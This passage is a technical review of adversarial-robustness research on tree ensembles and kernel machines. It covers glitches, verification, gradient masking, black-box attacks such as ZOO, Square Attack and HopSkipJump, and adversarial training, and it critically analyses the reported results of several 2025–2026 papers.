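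However, the ℓ∞ budgets were small, at most 0.03 for MNIST, 0.015 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.0008 for webspam. Andriushchenko and Hein used an ε of 0.3 for MNIST. At that budget, different trees' thresholds on the same pixel would have to be more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees could use any one pixel. The experiments do not show how accurate an ensemble could be under that restriction.

The restriction often made the models more robust, although that was not its purpose. At ε = 0.03 on MNIST, the large-spread ensemble had a robust accuracy of 97%, while the solver for standard ensembles could only narrow the standard model's to between 75% and 95%. There were exceptions, such as an ℓ1 budget of 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST, where the large-spread model scored 66% and the standard one 72%.

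Verification was usually much faster. For 500 webspam inputs at the largest ℓ∞ budget, it took 4 seconds, compared with 2,142 seconds for an existing tool on a standard ensemble of the same size. On MNIST, the existing tool was as fast or faster under ℓ∞. The main practical drawback is that the condition must be imposed during training, so a company with an existing XGBoost model would have to replace it.

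### Glitches

Robustness checks of this kind test whether the model labels any input near a particular one differently. Chandra and colleagues studied a different kind of fault, called a glitch, in 2025. A glitch consists of three inputs that lie close together and differ in only one feature, where the output at the middle input is either higher than at both others or lower than at both.

The stump example contains a glitch once the fourth stump is added. With feature 2 fixed at 0.60, the score is 0.9 when feature 1 is 0.44, −0.7 when it is 0.47 and 1.3 when it is 0.51, so the label changes from positive to negative and back as feature 1 rises by 0.07. Chandra and colleagues measure a glitch's size by dividing the smaller of the two jumps in score by the distance between the outer points, which here gives 1.6/0.07, or about 23.

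The original three stumps have adversarial examples but no glitches. As feature 1 falls from 0.55, the score drops from 2.1 to 0.1 and then to −1.1, and never rises. The label changes only once, which is enough for an attacker. A glitch requires the output to change back, but the starting input need not be correctly classified.

The distinction matters because some sensitivity is unavoidable. If a university admits every applicant above a certain grade, two applicants on either side of the cut-off will get different decisions, however close their grades are. A model that reproduces this rule is not robust at the cut-off, but it is not faulty. A model that rejects grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts 8.65 has a glitch, because no single cut-off could produce those decisions.

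Chandra and colleagues searched around sampled test inputs on ten models and found 5,440 robustness failures but only 177 glitches. In about four-fifths of the robustness failures, nearby training examples had different labels, so one would expect a boundary there. Glitches are therefore a more selective sign of model errors, but looking for them is a poor substitute for testing robustness against an attacker, who can exploit an expected boundary just as easily as an unexpected one.

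The search time depended heavily on the solver. On one of these models, which has 22 features, a mixed-integer program took an average of 29 seconds per feature to find a glitch or rule one out. Z3, the logic solver that VeriGB uses, reached its time limit of 5,000 seconds on all 22 features. This suggests that some of VeriGB's timeouts may have been due to the solver, although the search was for glitches rather than a robustness check.

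Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not tested this. They also leave open how to train models without glitches. The large-spread condition would remove some glitches, because it keeps different trees' thresholds on the same feature more than 2ε apart. A single tree could still create a glitch with two of its own thresholds. A robustness certificate rules out any glitch that changes the label, but only inside the region it covers.

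## Kernel machines against neural networks on images, 2026

Exact searches and certificates can establish how robust a particular tree ensemble is. For kernel machines, most of the evidence still comes from gradient attacks, which can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. The 2016 comparison on the digits 2 and 6 used such attacks and ranked a Gaussian-kernel SVM first. In November 2026, Yadav and colleagues published a much larger comparison, with several kinds of kernel machine, five image data sets and a black-box check on the gradient attacks.

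### Models, data and attacks

The comparison mainly involved three kernel machines that compute scores in the same form but are trained with different losses. For an example with label +1 and score f, the SVM's hinge loss is max(0, 1 − f), the loss of kernel logistic regression (KLR) is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and the loss of kernel ridge regression (KRR) is (1 − f)². At f = 2, these are 0, 0.13 and 1. Raising the score further would leave the hinge loss at 0, slightly reduce the KLR loss, and increase the KRR loss, which is lowest at f = 1. Because the losses differ in this way, a result for one of the three machines may not hold for the others.

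Yadav and colleagues tested each with two kernels, the Gaussian and the Laplacian. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the ℓ2 distance between two images and σ is the length scale, so σ = 2 is the same as γ = 0.125. The Laplacian kernel is exp(−r/σ). They also tested random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine with less computation, and recursive feature machines, which learn how much weight to give each direction in the input.

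The neural networks were mostly small, either fully connected with at most 256 units per layer or LeNet-5, an early convolutional design. The data sets were Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

For every type of model, they kept the version with the highest accuracy on unaltered validation images, without considering robustness. For KRR, for example, they tried eight length scales from 0.05 to 6 and five regularisation strengths.

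The reported accuracy is the lower of the results under two white-box attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a variant of the 2013 gradient attack that raises the loss, took 100 steps of size ε/10, where ε is the perturbation budget. APGD-CE, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, adapts its step size. The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.1/255 to 55/255, and the ℓ2 budgets for ten-class problems ranged from 0.5 to 6.

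### How fast accuracy falls

The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD, with the ℓ∞ budget in grey levels out of 255. WideResNet, a much larger convolutional network, was added as a check.

| Data | Budget | LeNet | WideResNet | Laplacian KRR | Laplacian KLR | Laplacian SVM | Gaussian SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 88.2 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| | 1 | 84.0 | 77.6 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 88.4 | 86.3 |
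| | 8 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 73.0 | 69.1 | 50.7 |
| | 20 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 48.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
| KMNIST | 0 | 95.5 | 98.6 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 93.1 |
| | 8 | 87.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| | 20 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 69.5 | 62.6 | 60.4 | 49.5 |
| | 40 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| QMNIST | 0 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 98.2 | – | – | – |
| | 8 | 96.4 | 98.3 | 96.5 | – | – | – |
| | 20 | 79.7 | 75.9 | 89.6 | – | – | – |

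Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines lose accuracy more slowly than networks with standard training as perturbations grow. Their Fashion-MNIST results support this at every perturbation budget of one grey level or more. Laplacian KRR and LeNet are equally accurate on unaltered images, but at eight grey levels KRR is almost 40 percentage points more accurate.

On KMNIST, Laplacian KRR beat LeNet only at larger budgets. At eight grey levels, LeNet was more accurate than every kernel machine in the table. Laplacian KRR had lost 6 points of accuracy and LeNet 8, but Laplacian KRR had started 3 points behind. It overtook LeNet at 12 grey levels, with 82.5% against 80.2%. On QMNIST, the two were level at eight grey levels and 10 points apart at 20.

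In the paper's tables, the Gaussian SVM outperforms LeNet on Fashion-MNIST but not on KMNIST, although the paper states that both Laplacian and Gaussian SVMs outperform LeNet on ten-class problems. On KMNIST, the Gaussian SVM's accuracy had fallen by 10 points at a budget of eight grey levels, a larger drop than LeNet's, and it stayed below LeNet's at every budget up to 40.

The gaps were largest on two-class problems. On Fashion-MNIST classes 0 and 8 (T-shirts and bags), Gaussian KLR was 70.3 percentage points more accurate than the fully connected network at 20 grey levels.

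### The SVM and its relatives

The most striking result in the paper comes from Gaussian KLR on KMNIST at ε = 40/255.

| Model | Accuracy at 40/255 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian KLR | 73.4% |
| LeNet, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Gaussian SVM | 16.2% |
| Gaussian KRR | 12.5% |

The SVM's 16.2% is uncertain, because the paper's table of PGD results lists 3.9% for the same kernel, data and budget. With either figure, the Gaussian SVM was less robust than both adversarially trained networks, so KLR's success is weak evidence about SVMs.

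Neither the logistic loss nor the Gaussian kernel alone explains the 73.4%, since Laplacian KLR and Gaussian KRR each kept 12.5%. The networks also faced a hard test, because Yadav and colleagues had trained them against changes of up to 16/255 on KMNIST but attacked them with changes of up to 40/255.

KLR's robustness comes with more errors on unaltered images. Gaussian KLR misclassified 13.0% of Fashion-MNIST images, compared with 9.5% for LeNet, and 2.5% of QMNIST digits, compared with 1.1% for LeNet.

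A model's robust accuracy could be high because a few images are very hard to attack, so Yadav and colleagues also estimated the minimal perturbation for each image, using a binary search over attack budgets. For the median image, fooling KLR took a larger ℓ∞ change than fooling either adversarially trained network on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, and nearly twice as large on KMNIST. The estimates depend on the same kind of gradient attack, so misleading gradients would inflate them too.

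In a 2021 MIT master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang found kernel classifiers and neural networks "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues cite the thesis as evidence that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels are not robust, but report that kernel machines are robust with a Laplacian kernel or a properly tuned Gaussian kernel.

The disagreement over the Gaussian SVM is smaller than it sounds. At 20 grey levels, the 2026 model classified 8% of Fashion-MNIST images correctly, compared with 0.2% for LeNet, but few people would call 8% robust. On KMNIST, the SVM did worse than LeNet. The newer results for KLR and the Laplacian kernel conflict more clearly with a general claim about kernel classifiers. Wang also argued that accuracy and robust accuracy are more likely than not to conflict, so anyone who wants robustness should choose the model family or training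 method for it. KLR's low clean accuracy and high robustness fit this view.

### Larger networks, photographs and tables

WideResNet was more accurate than LeNet on unaltered images, but its accuracy fell sooner as the perturbation budget grew. On Fashion-MNIST, a change of one grey level lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points. On KMNIST and QMNIST, however, it was more accurate than LeNet and every kernel machine in the main table for changes of up to 12 grey levels. At 12 grey levels, it scored 84.2% on KMNIST and 96.7% on QMNIST.

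Yadav and colleagues infer that KRR's advantage over LeNet is not due to LeNet's size. That is reasonable for large budgets, but they trained WideResNet only in the standard way. The comparison includes no network that is both large and adversarially trained, as those at the top of robustness benchmarks are.

Results on photographs were mixed. The CIFAR-10 tests covered only five pairs of classes, such as dogs and ships. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five pairs, by up to 4 points. LeNet matched the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and was more robust under ℓ∞ attacks. On SVHN, Laplacian kernel ridge regression and the fully connected network were about equally robust, and a Gaussian recursive feature machine did best.

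They also tested KRR and recursive feature machines on three two-class tabular datasets: phishing websites, bank marketing and census incomes (Adult). The attack, CaFA, learns rules that valid rows satisfy, changes a row to make the model misclassify it, and then repairs any violations of the rules. The next table shows accuracy on unaltered rows and after the full attack at ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.075.

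| Data | Fully connected network | KRR | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.8% → 42.0% → 31.5% | 92.6% → 31.1% → 32.2% | 95.2% → 63.5% → 41.8% |
| Bank marketing | 87.8% → 84.3% → 64.6% | 89.7% → 85.7% → 85.9% | 89.7% → 75.0% → 70.8% |
| Adult | 84.3% → 64.2% → 60.0% | 72.4% → 51.2% → 40.0% | 80.8% → 38.0% → 30.4% |

The paper describes kernel machines as more robust than the neural network on the phishing and bank marketing datasets, but no single kernel machine was clearly more robust on both. KRR did well on bank marketing, and the recursive feature machine did well on phishing. The network was much more robust on the Adult dataset.

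The accuracies count only rows that satisfied the learned rules, so different entries may cover different rows. This may be why KRR's accuracy on bank marketing rose slightly with the larger budget. Yadav and colleagues tested no SVMs or tree ensembles on these tables and suggest comparing with gradient-boosted trees in future work.

### How a narrow kernel hides the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes how gradients can mislead an attacker. They can be wrong, missing, random because the model is random, or too small to use. This last problem is the main risk with a Gaussian kernel.

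A training image at distance r contributes a term of size (r/σ²)exp(−r²/2σ²) to the gradient, times its weight. Suppose an attacker's image is 4 away from the nearest training image of its own class and 8 away from the nearest one of another class. The contributions for three length scales, with weights of 1, are:

| σ | Own class, distance 4 | Other class, distance 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
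| 1 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 8 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |

At σ = 1, the pull towards the other class is almost zero, as in the earlier example with two training points. At σ = 0.5, it is so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero.

Selecting models by clean accuracy does not rule out kernels so narrow that attacks fail, since accuracy barely changed over the range of γ in which Han and Rubinstein's attacks stopped working. The length scales tried for KLR in 2026 were 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and some of these could easily be that narrow.

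Cross-entropy, the loss used in the 2026 attacks, does not remove the problem either. It depends only on the differences between class scores, and with two classes its gradient points in the direction that lowers f₁ − f₂ fastest. Han and Rubinstein had considered attacking this difference but rejected the idea because both scores can fall together while the original class still has the higher score.

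### What the black-box check found

Yadav and colleagues checked for gradient masking by repeating many attacks with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. SPSA adds a random pattern of +α and −α to the original image's pixels, separately subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the two losses. Suppose the loss has the gradient (3, 1). The slope along the pattern (1, 1) is 4, which gives the estimate (4, 4). The slope along (1, −1) is 2, which gives (2, −2). The average of the two estimates is (3, 1), the true gradient.

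If SPSA had found more adversarial examples than PGD, the exact gradients would have been suspect. The table compares them at 20 grey levels.

| Model and data | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian KRR, KMNIST | 69.5% | 83.4% |
| Laplacian SVM, Fashion-MNIST | 34.8% | 66.6% |
| Gaussian SVM, KMNIST | 49.5% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian random features, Fashion-MNIST | 6.9% | 16.0% |
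| Laplacian random features, KMNIST | 81.1% | 8.6% |

SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD on all the kernel machines and on the Gaussian random-feature classifiers. The Laplacian random-feature classifiers looked more robust under PGD than any other model in the table, but SPSA reduced their accuracy to roughly the level of guessing.

A random-feature classifier adds up many waves of the form cos(w·x), with the frequencies w drawn at random. For the Laplacian kernel, their distribution has heavy tails, so some frequencies are very large. Yadav and colleagues attribute the gradient masking to these. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the loss is x + 0.001 sin(10,000x). The ripple is tiny, but the exact slope swings between −9 and 11, so it often has the wrong sign. SPSA with α = 0.001 compares the loss at two points 0.002 apart, which always gives a slope between 0.46 and 1.54.

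Among the random-feature classifiers that passed, those with more features were generally more robust. A Gaussian one with 50,000 features kept 42.9% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under perturbations of eight grey levels, better than LeNet but worse than the Gaussian SVM.

The check is weaker evidence about the kernel machines. SPSA averaged 16 random patterns per gradient estimate (32 for KLR), while an image has 784 pixels. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, an estimate from 16 patterns typically points about 82 degrees away from the true gradient. An attack this noisy would usually find fewer adversarial examples than PGD, even if PGD were missing many.

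SPSA also estimates the slope only from points very close to the input. The step α was at most 0.001, a quarter of a grey level. That is large enough to average out rapid small variations in the score, but where a narrow Gaussian kernel leaves the score flat or sloping away from the boundary, SPSA's estimate will be just as unhelpful. Yadav and colleagues think their attacks should work well because kernel machines have smooth loss surfaces, but a smooth surface can still be too flat to guide an attack.

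The published tables give SPSA figures for Gaussian KLR on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but not on KMNIST, where its score of 73.4% is the result that most needs checking. SPSA was not run on SVHN either.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) surveys tests for gradient masking and lists, as one sign of sound gradients, that gradient-based attacks succeed more often than gradient-free ones. However, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues constructed a defence that passed a popular checklist of five such signs even though masked gradients were the main source of its apparent robustness.

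### Stronger checks

Raising the perturbation budget is a simple way to test the attack. At ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can keep more than about 10% robust accuracy on ten equally common classes. If Gaussian KLR stayed well above 10% at that budget, the attack would be missing adversarial images that exist. The largest budget used in 2026 was 55/255.

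Han and Rubinstein's quotient attack and the label-only attacks used on trees are also less likely to stall where the score is nearly flat. An attacker could also make adversarial examples for a wide-kernel machine and test whether they fool the narrow-kernel one. Plotting the loss around an image can reveal obstacles too, as it did in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), where the loss surface around a defended network was full of spikes.

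A certificate would be more conclusive than any attack. Ranzato and Zanella's tool SAVer, from *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, bounds the scores an SVM can give when each pixel varies within the budget. Plain interval arithmetic can be too loose for this, as it can for networks. In their example with four support vectors, it gives a range of −9.2 to 12.7, which leaves the label undecided. Tracking how each similarity depends on the inputs narrows the range to between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the label cannot change.

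SAVer proved a larger share of MNIST images robust for SVMs than DeepPoly did for neural networks. The difference may be partly due to how tight each tool's bounds are. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) presents another way to certify the robustness of kernel SVMs. Like SVM scores, the scores from kernel ridge regression (KRR) and kernel logistic regression (KLR) are weighted sums of similarities, so similar bounds could apply to them.

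### Smoothness, length scale and feature learning

The Laplacian and Gaussian kernels belong to the Matérn family, in which a parameter ν sets the smoothness of the learned function. The Laplacian kernel has ν = ½, and the Gaussian is the limit as ν grows without bound. The table shows how similarity falls with distance.

| Distance | Laplacian | Matérn, ν = 3/2 | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.905 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
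| σ | 0.368 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| 4σ | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.0003 |

Yadav and colleagues varied ν in KRR and kept the length scale and regularisation fixed. On SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, robust accuracy fell as ν rose and the kernel became smoother. There was no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST.

They do not explain this, but the shape of the kernels may be the reason. Moving an input from 4σ to 3.9σ away from a training image raises the Laplacian similarity by 11% and the Gaussian similarity by 48%. When most training images are far away, a small change to the input can therefore alter their relative influence much more under a Gaussian kernel.

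A shorter length scale generally made Laplacian KRR more robust at larger perturbation budgets but often lowered clean accuracy somewhat. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect varied more between data sets. Both results come from PGD attacks alone, so gradient masking could account for part of any gain from a narrow Gaussian kernel. Regularisation had little effect except at high strengths, where it improved robustness to large perturbations on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST but not consistently on SVHN.

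Feature learning raised accuracy and usually lowered robustness. A recursive feature machine trains a kernel machine, averages the outer products of its gradients over the training data to get a matrix M, and trains again with distances √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)). Directions in which the score changed quickly then count for more. If M has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.2 in the first feature and 0.05 in the second. This helps an attacker if the directions that count for more are also the ones that change the label.

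On SVHN, feature learning raised the clean accuracy of a Gaussian kernel machine from 62.6% to 82.5%. Under attacks of two grey levels, the learned version was still slightly ahead, with 56.6% against 53.9%, but at eight grey levels it fell to 21.3%, below the original's 34.4%. The original's length scale was 0.05, the smallest tested. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, two SVHN photographs that differ by five grey levels in every value are about 1 apart, and their similarity under this kernel is about e⁻²⁰⁰. The original's robustness is therefore especially likely to be overestimated.

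### Adversarial training with a gradient penalty

Adversarial training is difficult for a kernel machine because finding the worst permitted version of each training image is a non-convex problem, and because the trained model may not be a weighted sum of similarities to the training images. Yadav and colleagues therefore use an approximation.

For a small change δ, the score is roughly f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ, and the loss is roughly

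ℓ(f(x)) + ℓ′(f(x))∇f(x)·δ.

As with a linear SVM, the worst ℓ∞ change moves every pixel by the full ε, which turns the last term into ε|ℓ′(f(x))|‖∇f(x)‖₁. This product is not convex in f, which makes training difficult. But the slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1, so replacing |ℓ′| by 1 can only increase the term. Training then minimises

Σ [ℓ(f(xᵢ)) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

which is convex for two-class problems. The new term penalises a score that changes quickly around the training images.

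An image with label +1, a score of 2 and a gradient of (3, −1) has an ordinary loss of 0.127. If the score is linear nearby, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can lower it to 1.6 and raise the loss to 0.184. The first-order estimate of the raised loss is 0.175, but the convex version gives 0.527 because it replaces |ℓ′| by 1. This treats a confidently classified image as if it were badly misclassified, so training may flatten the score more than necessary.

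The penalty can also be too small, because it measures the slope only at the training images. A Gaussian similarity has zero slope at its centre, so with a very narrow kernel, the score could be nearly flat at every training image and still drop steeply a short distance away.

The solution includes the kernel's derivatives as well as the kernel itself, so the kernel must be smooth everywhere. This rules out the Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp point at zero distance. For ten-class problems, Yadav and colleagues double the penalty and apply it to the class score with the largest gradient. A general solution for 60,000 images of 784 pixels would have about 471 million coefficients. Yadav and colleagues restrict the solution's form, which reduces the coefficients to about 48 million but makes the problem non-convex again.

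They named the resulting method MARK and applied it to Gaussian KLR. On KMNIST, the model classified 88.4% of unaltered images correctly. Under PGD at 20 grey levels, it classified 82.4% correctly, compared with 57.6% for standard LeNet. It was also the hardest model to fool in the image-by-image test on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST. Training took about 24 hours for a ten-class problem, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary KLR and 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet.

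Earlier methods avoided the difficult search by letting the attacker move the image's representation in the kernel's feature space, where the score is linear. Wu, Hu and Gu did this for SVMs in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021), building on the bound of Xu and colleagues. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, derived an exact worst case for the squared loss:

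(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²,

where δ is the largest move in feature space. If the target y is 1, the score is 0.8, ‖f‖ = 2 and δ = 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.16, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.04. They minimise the total by solving a series of weighted KRR problems.

This gives an upper bound on the worst loss from changes to the input itself, provided that δ is large enough to cover them. With σ = 2, an ℓ∞ budget of eight grey levels on a 784-pixel image can move its representation by up to 0.43, but most moves of that size in feature space do not correspond to any image. Yadav and colleagues consider such bounds often too conservative, and MARK instead penalises the slope with respect to the pixels. But Ribeiro and colleagues report good results against input perturbations in their regression experiments, and their method avoids MARK's linear approximation.

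## Random forests and XGBoost in phishing and intrusion detection, 2026

Companies often use tree ensembles to detect phishing and network intrusions, where attackers have a clear motive to evade them. Robustness tests are even more likely to be misleading for tree ensembles than for kernel machines, because trees have no useful gradient. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested random forests and XGBoost with three black-box attacks and got very different results from each.

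They used four data sets, each with a malicious and a legitimate class:

- Phishing URL has 10,000 examples with 48 features of web addresses and pages.
- UNSW-NB15 has 82,332 records of network traffic with 43 features.
- NF-ToN-IoT covers networks of connected devices. They sampled 40,000 traffic records with 10 features.
- HIKARI-2021 covers encrypted traffic. They sampled 20,000 records with 83 features.

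They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and set ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3, so the attacker could move each feature by at most 0.3 standard deviations. Their robustness index is the mean accuracy under attack over this range:

RI = (1/0.3) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, for ε from 0 to 0.3.

For example, if accuracy is 0.98, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10 at budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, joining the points with straight lines gives an index of 0.41. Rajhans and Khawarev used ten budgets. As with any attack-based measure, a low index is more informative than a high one.

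### Three attacks without gradients

ZOO, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) designed for neural networks, estimates the gradient from the model's scores. It measures the result with one feature raised by a tiny amount h and again with that feature lowered by h from its original value, then divides the difference by 2h. It then moves the feature in the direction that helps the attacker and goes on to another. For pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, h was 0.0001. Rajhans and Khawarev used a one-sided version, which compares the result at the raised value with the result at the original, and moved each feature according to the sign of its estimated slope.

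*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also uses scores but does not estimate gradients. Its version for ℓ∞ budgets starts by moving every pixel by +ε or −ε. Each step then moves all the pixels in a random square to one end of their permitted range, and keeps the change only if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Squares suit image networks, which process neighbouring pixels together. Neighbouring columns of a table may be unrelated, but the attack still works there as a random search over groups of features.

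HopSkipJump needs only labels. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start from an input that the model already misclassifies and repeat three steps:

1. Halve the interval between this input and the original until the point lies almost on the decision boundary.
2. Try small random moves from there and average their directions, counting a move as positive if the model gets the result wrong and negative if it gets it right. The average points roughly into the misclassified region.
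3. Step in that direction, then search back towards the original, which should end at a closer point on the boundary.

The attack finds smaller changes when it makes more queries. On a network trained on MNIST, its median ℓ2 change fell from 2.46 after 1,000 queries to 1.48 after 20,000. Its designers started with 100 random moves per estimate, but Rajhans and Khawarev used 20 and stopped after eight rounds.

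### Why ZOO fails on a flat leaf

Suppose a tree scores a page 1.0 (phishing) if its standardised address length is at least 0.50, and −1.0 otherwise. A phishing page has a standardised length of 0.55.

ZOO estimates the slope by comparing the scores at 0.5501 and 0.5499. Both scores are 1.0, so the estimate is 0, although the label changes only 0.05 away. The estimate is useful only if a threshold lies between the two test values. If a feature had 20 thresholds spread evenly over one unit, this would happen about 0.4% of the time.

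With a budget of 0.1, Square Attack might first try 0.65, where the score is still 1.0, and discard the change. When it tries 0.45, the score drops to −1.0 and the attack succeeds. HopSkipJump could start from a misclassified value of 0.15 and test 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.475, narrowing the range that contains the threshold. Both attacks work despite the flat leaf because their steps are large enough to leave it.

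### What the three attacks found

The table gives each model's accuracy on unaltered records and its robustness index under each attack.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
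| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, ZOO had almost no effect on XGBoost, but Square Attack cut the same model's average accuracy to 36.2%, so testing with ZOO alone would overstate its robustness. Over five repetitions with different random seeds, the average gap between XGBoost's two indices was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every data set, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

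ZOO did not fail for lack of queries, since it made 980 per record at each budget on the phishing data, while Square Attack made 150. XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970 whether ZOO estimated slopes for 12% of the features or all of them. In another test, the index stayed at 0.920 whether ZOO took 20 steps or 200. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's flat surface, but they do not report varying h. In the single-tree example, a two-sided comparison with h = 0.1 would test 0.65 and 0.45 and detect the threshold, so ZOO might have done much better with a larger h.

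ZOO's changes altered XGBoost's SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features. An input affects these values only through the results of the trees' threshold tests, so the changes must have crossed some thresholds. However, they mostly did not move the score in the direction the attack needed.

ZOO was more effective against the forests. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that averaging many trees makes the boundary smoother. A forest's score is still flat between thresholds, but it can have many more of them, so a small step is more likely to cross one. On the phishing data, the forest's 200 trees of depth 12 could have up to 819,000 splits, compared with 12,600 for XGBoost's 200 trees of depth 6. Rajhans and Khawarev also suggest that ZOO works better when there are fewer features, citing the forest's index of only 0.679 on the ten-feature data. But the index was even lower, at 0.654,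 on HIKARI-2021, which has the most features.

Under Square Attack, the random forest was far more robust than XGBoost on the phishing data (0.793 against 0.362) but less robust on UNSW-NB15 (0.184 against 0.299), where its accuracy fell almost to zero at budgets above 0.167. HopSkipJump did not reproduce this reversal, since the forest scored 0.844 and XGBoost 0.806. The forest's low score under Square Attack shows that it is fragile on UNSW-NB15, but XGBoost could be equally fragile there if the attack searched its trees less effectively. The exact search of Kantchelian and colleagues could determine which model is more robust.

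Small differences in the table mean little because the attacks used few test records. ZOO and Square Attack used 300, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 3 percentage points. HopSkipJump used 120, which raises it to about 5. The 0.022 difference in accuracy between the two models on NF-ToN-IoT under Square Attack is less than one standard error.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, but an intruder usually gains only from making malicious traffic look legitimate. On the two balanced data sets with near-perfect clean accuracy, the Square Attack indices are all between 0.44 and 0.49. The attack could produce these values by flipping the predictions for nearly all records of one class and few of the other. Recall on the malicious records would show whether the intruder benefits.

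### Flat outputs as a defence

In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) added XGBoost and LightGBM to an intrusion detector that combined a random forest, an SVM, logistic regression and a neural network. They argue that boosted trees offer protection because their gradient is zero almost everywhere, which makes gradient-based attack directions "largely uninformative".

XGBoost's flat outputs hinder attacks that estimate gradients, and its high indices under ZOO support this. But Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced XGBoost's index to between 0.299 and 0.460 on all four data sets. Flat outputs therefore protect against some search methods but not against adversarial examples in general.

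Zaman and Shahzad's experiment could not have revealed the problem, because they never attacked XGBoost or LightGBM directly. They used the gradient-sign method to make adversarial records for the neural network and ZOO to make them for the random forest. They then passed the records through a screen for unusual inputs, a filter that smooths the feature values, and a vote among all six models.

On attacked records from the CIC-IDS-2017 data set, the neural network alone was 72.0% accurate and the full defence was 84.5% accurate. The paper reports this as a gain of 17.4 percentage points, but it is a gain of 12.5 points, or 17.4% of the original figure. The undefended SVM was more accurate than the full defence, at 86.5%. Its precision and F1 score match those of a model that gives every record the same label when 86.5% of the records belong to that class. If the test data had that split,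 such a model would also have been more accurate than the full defence.

The clean and attacked results are also hard to compare. Logistic regression was 69.4% accurate on clean records and 86.0% on attacked ones. This suggests that the two test sets had different mixtures of classes or that the model also gave nearly every attacked record the same label.

### The neural network's index

Rajhans and Khawarev also tested a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Its index on the phishing data was 0.610, compared with 0.362 for XGBoost under Square Attack. This does not show that the network was more robust, because it faced only two gradient attacks, the one-step gradient-sign method and PGD, while the trees faced only the black-box attacks.

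The 0.610 came from the one-step attack. PGD, which should have been stronger, only lowered the index to 0.725. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to clipping, which pulls each step back inside the budget. A simpler explanation is that PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. In a separate test on UNSW-NB15, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the network's index from 0.761 to 0.674, below the one-step attack's 0.713. A properly tuned attack would probably have lowered the 0.610 as well.

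The test samples may also have differed. According to the methods description, the gradient attacks used the full test set and the black-box attacks used a subset, but a note elsewhere mentions 300 samples for the network too.

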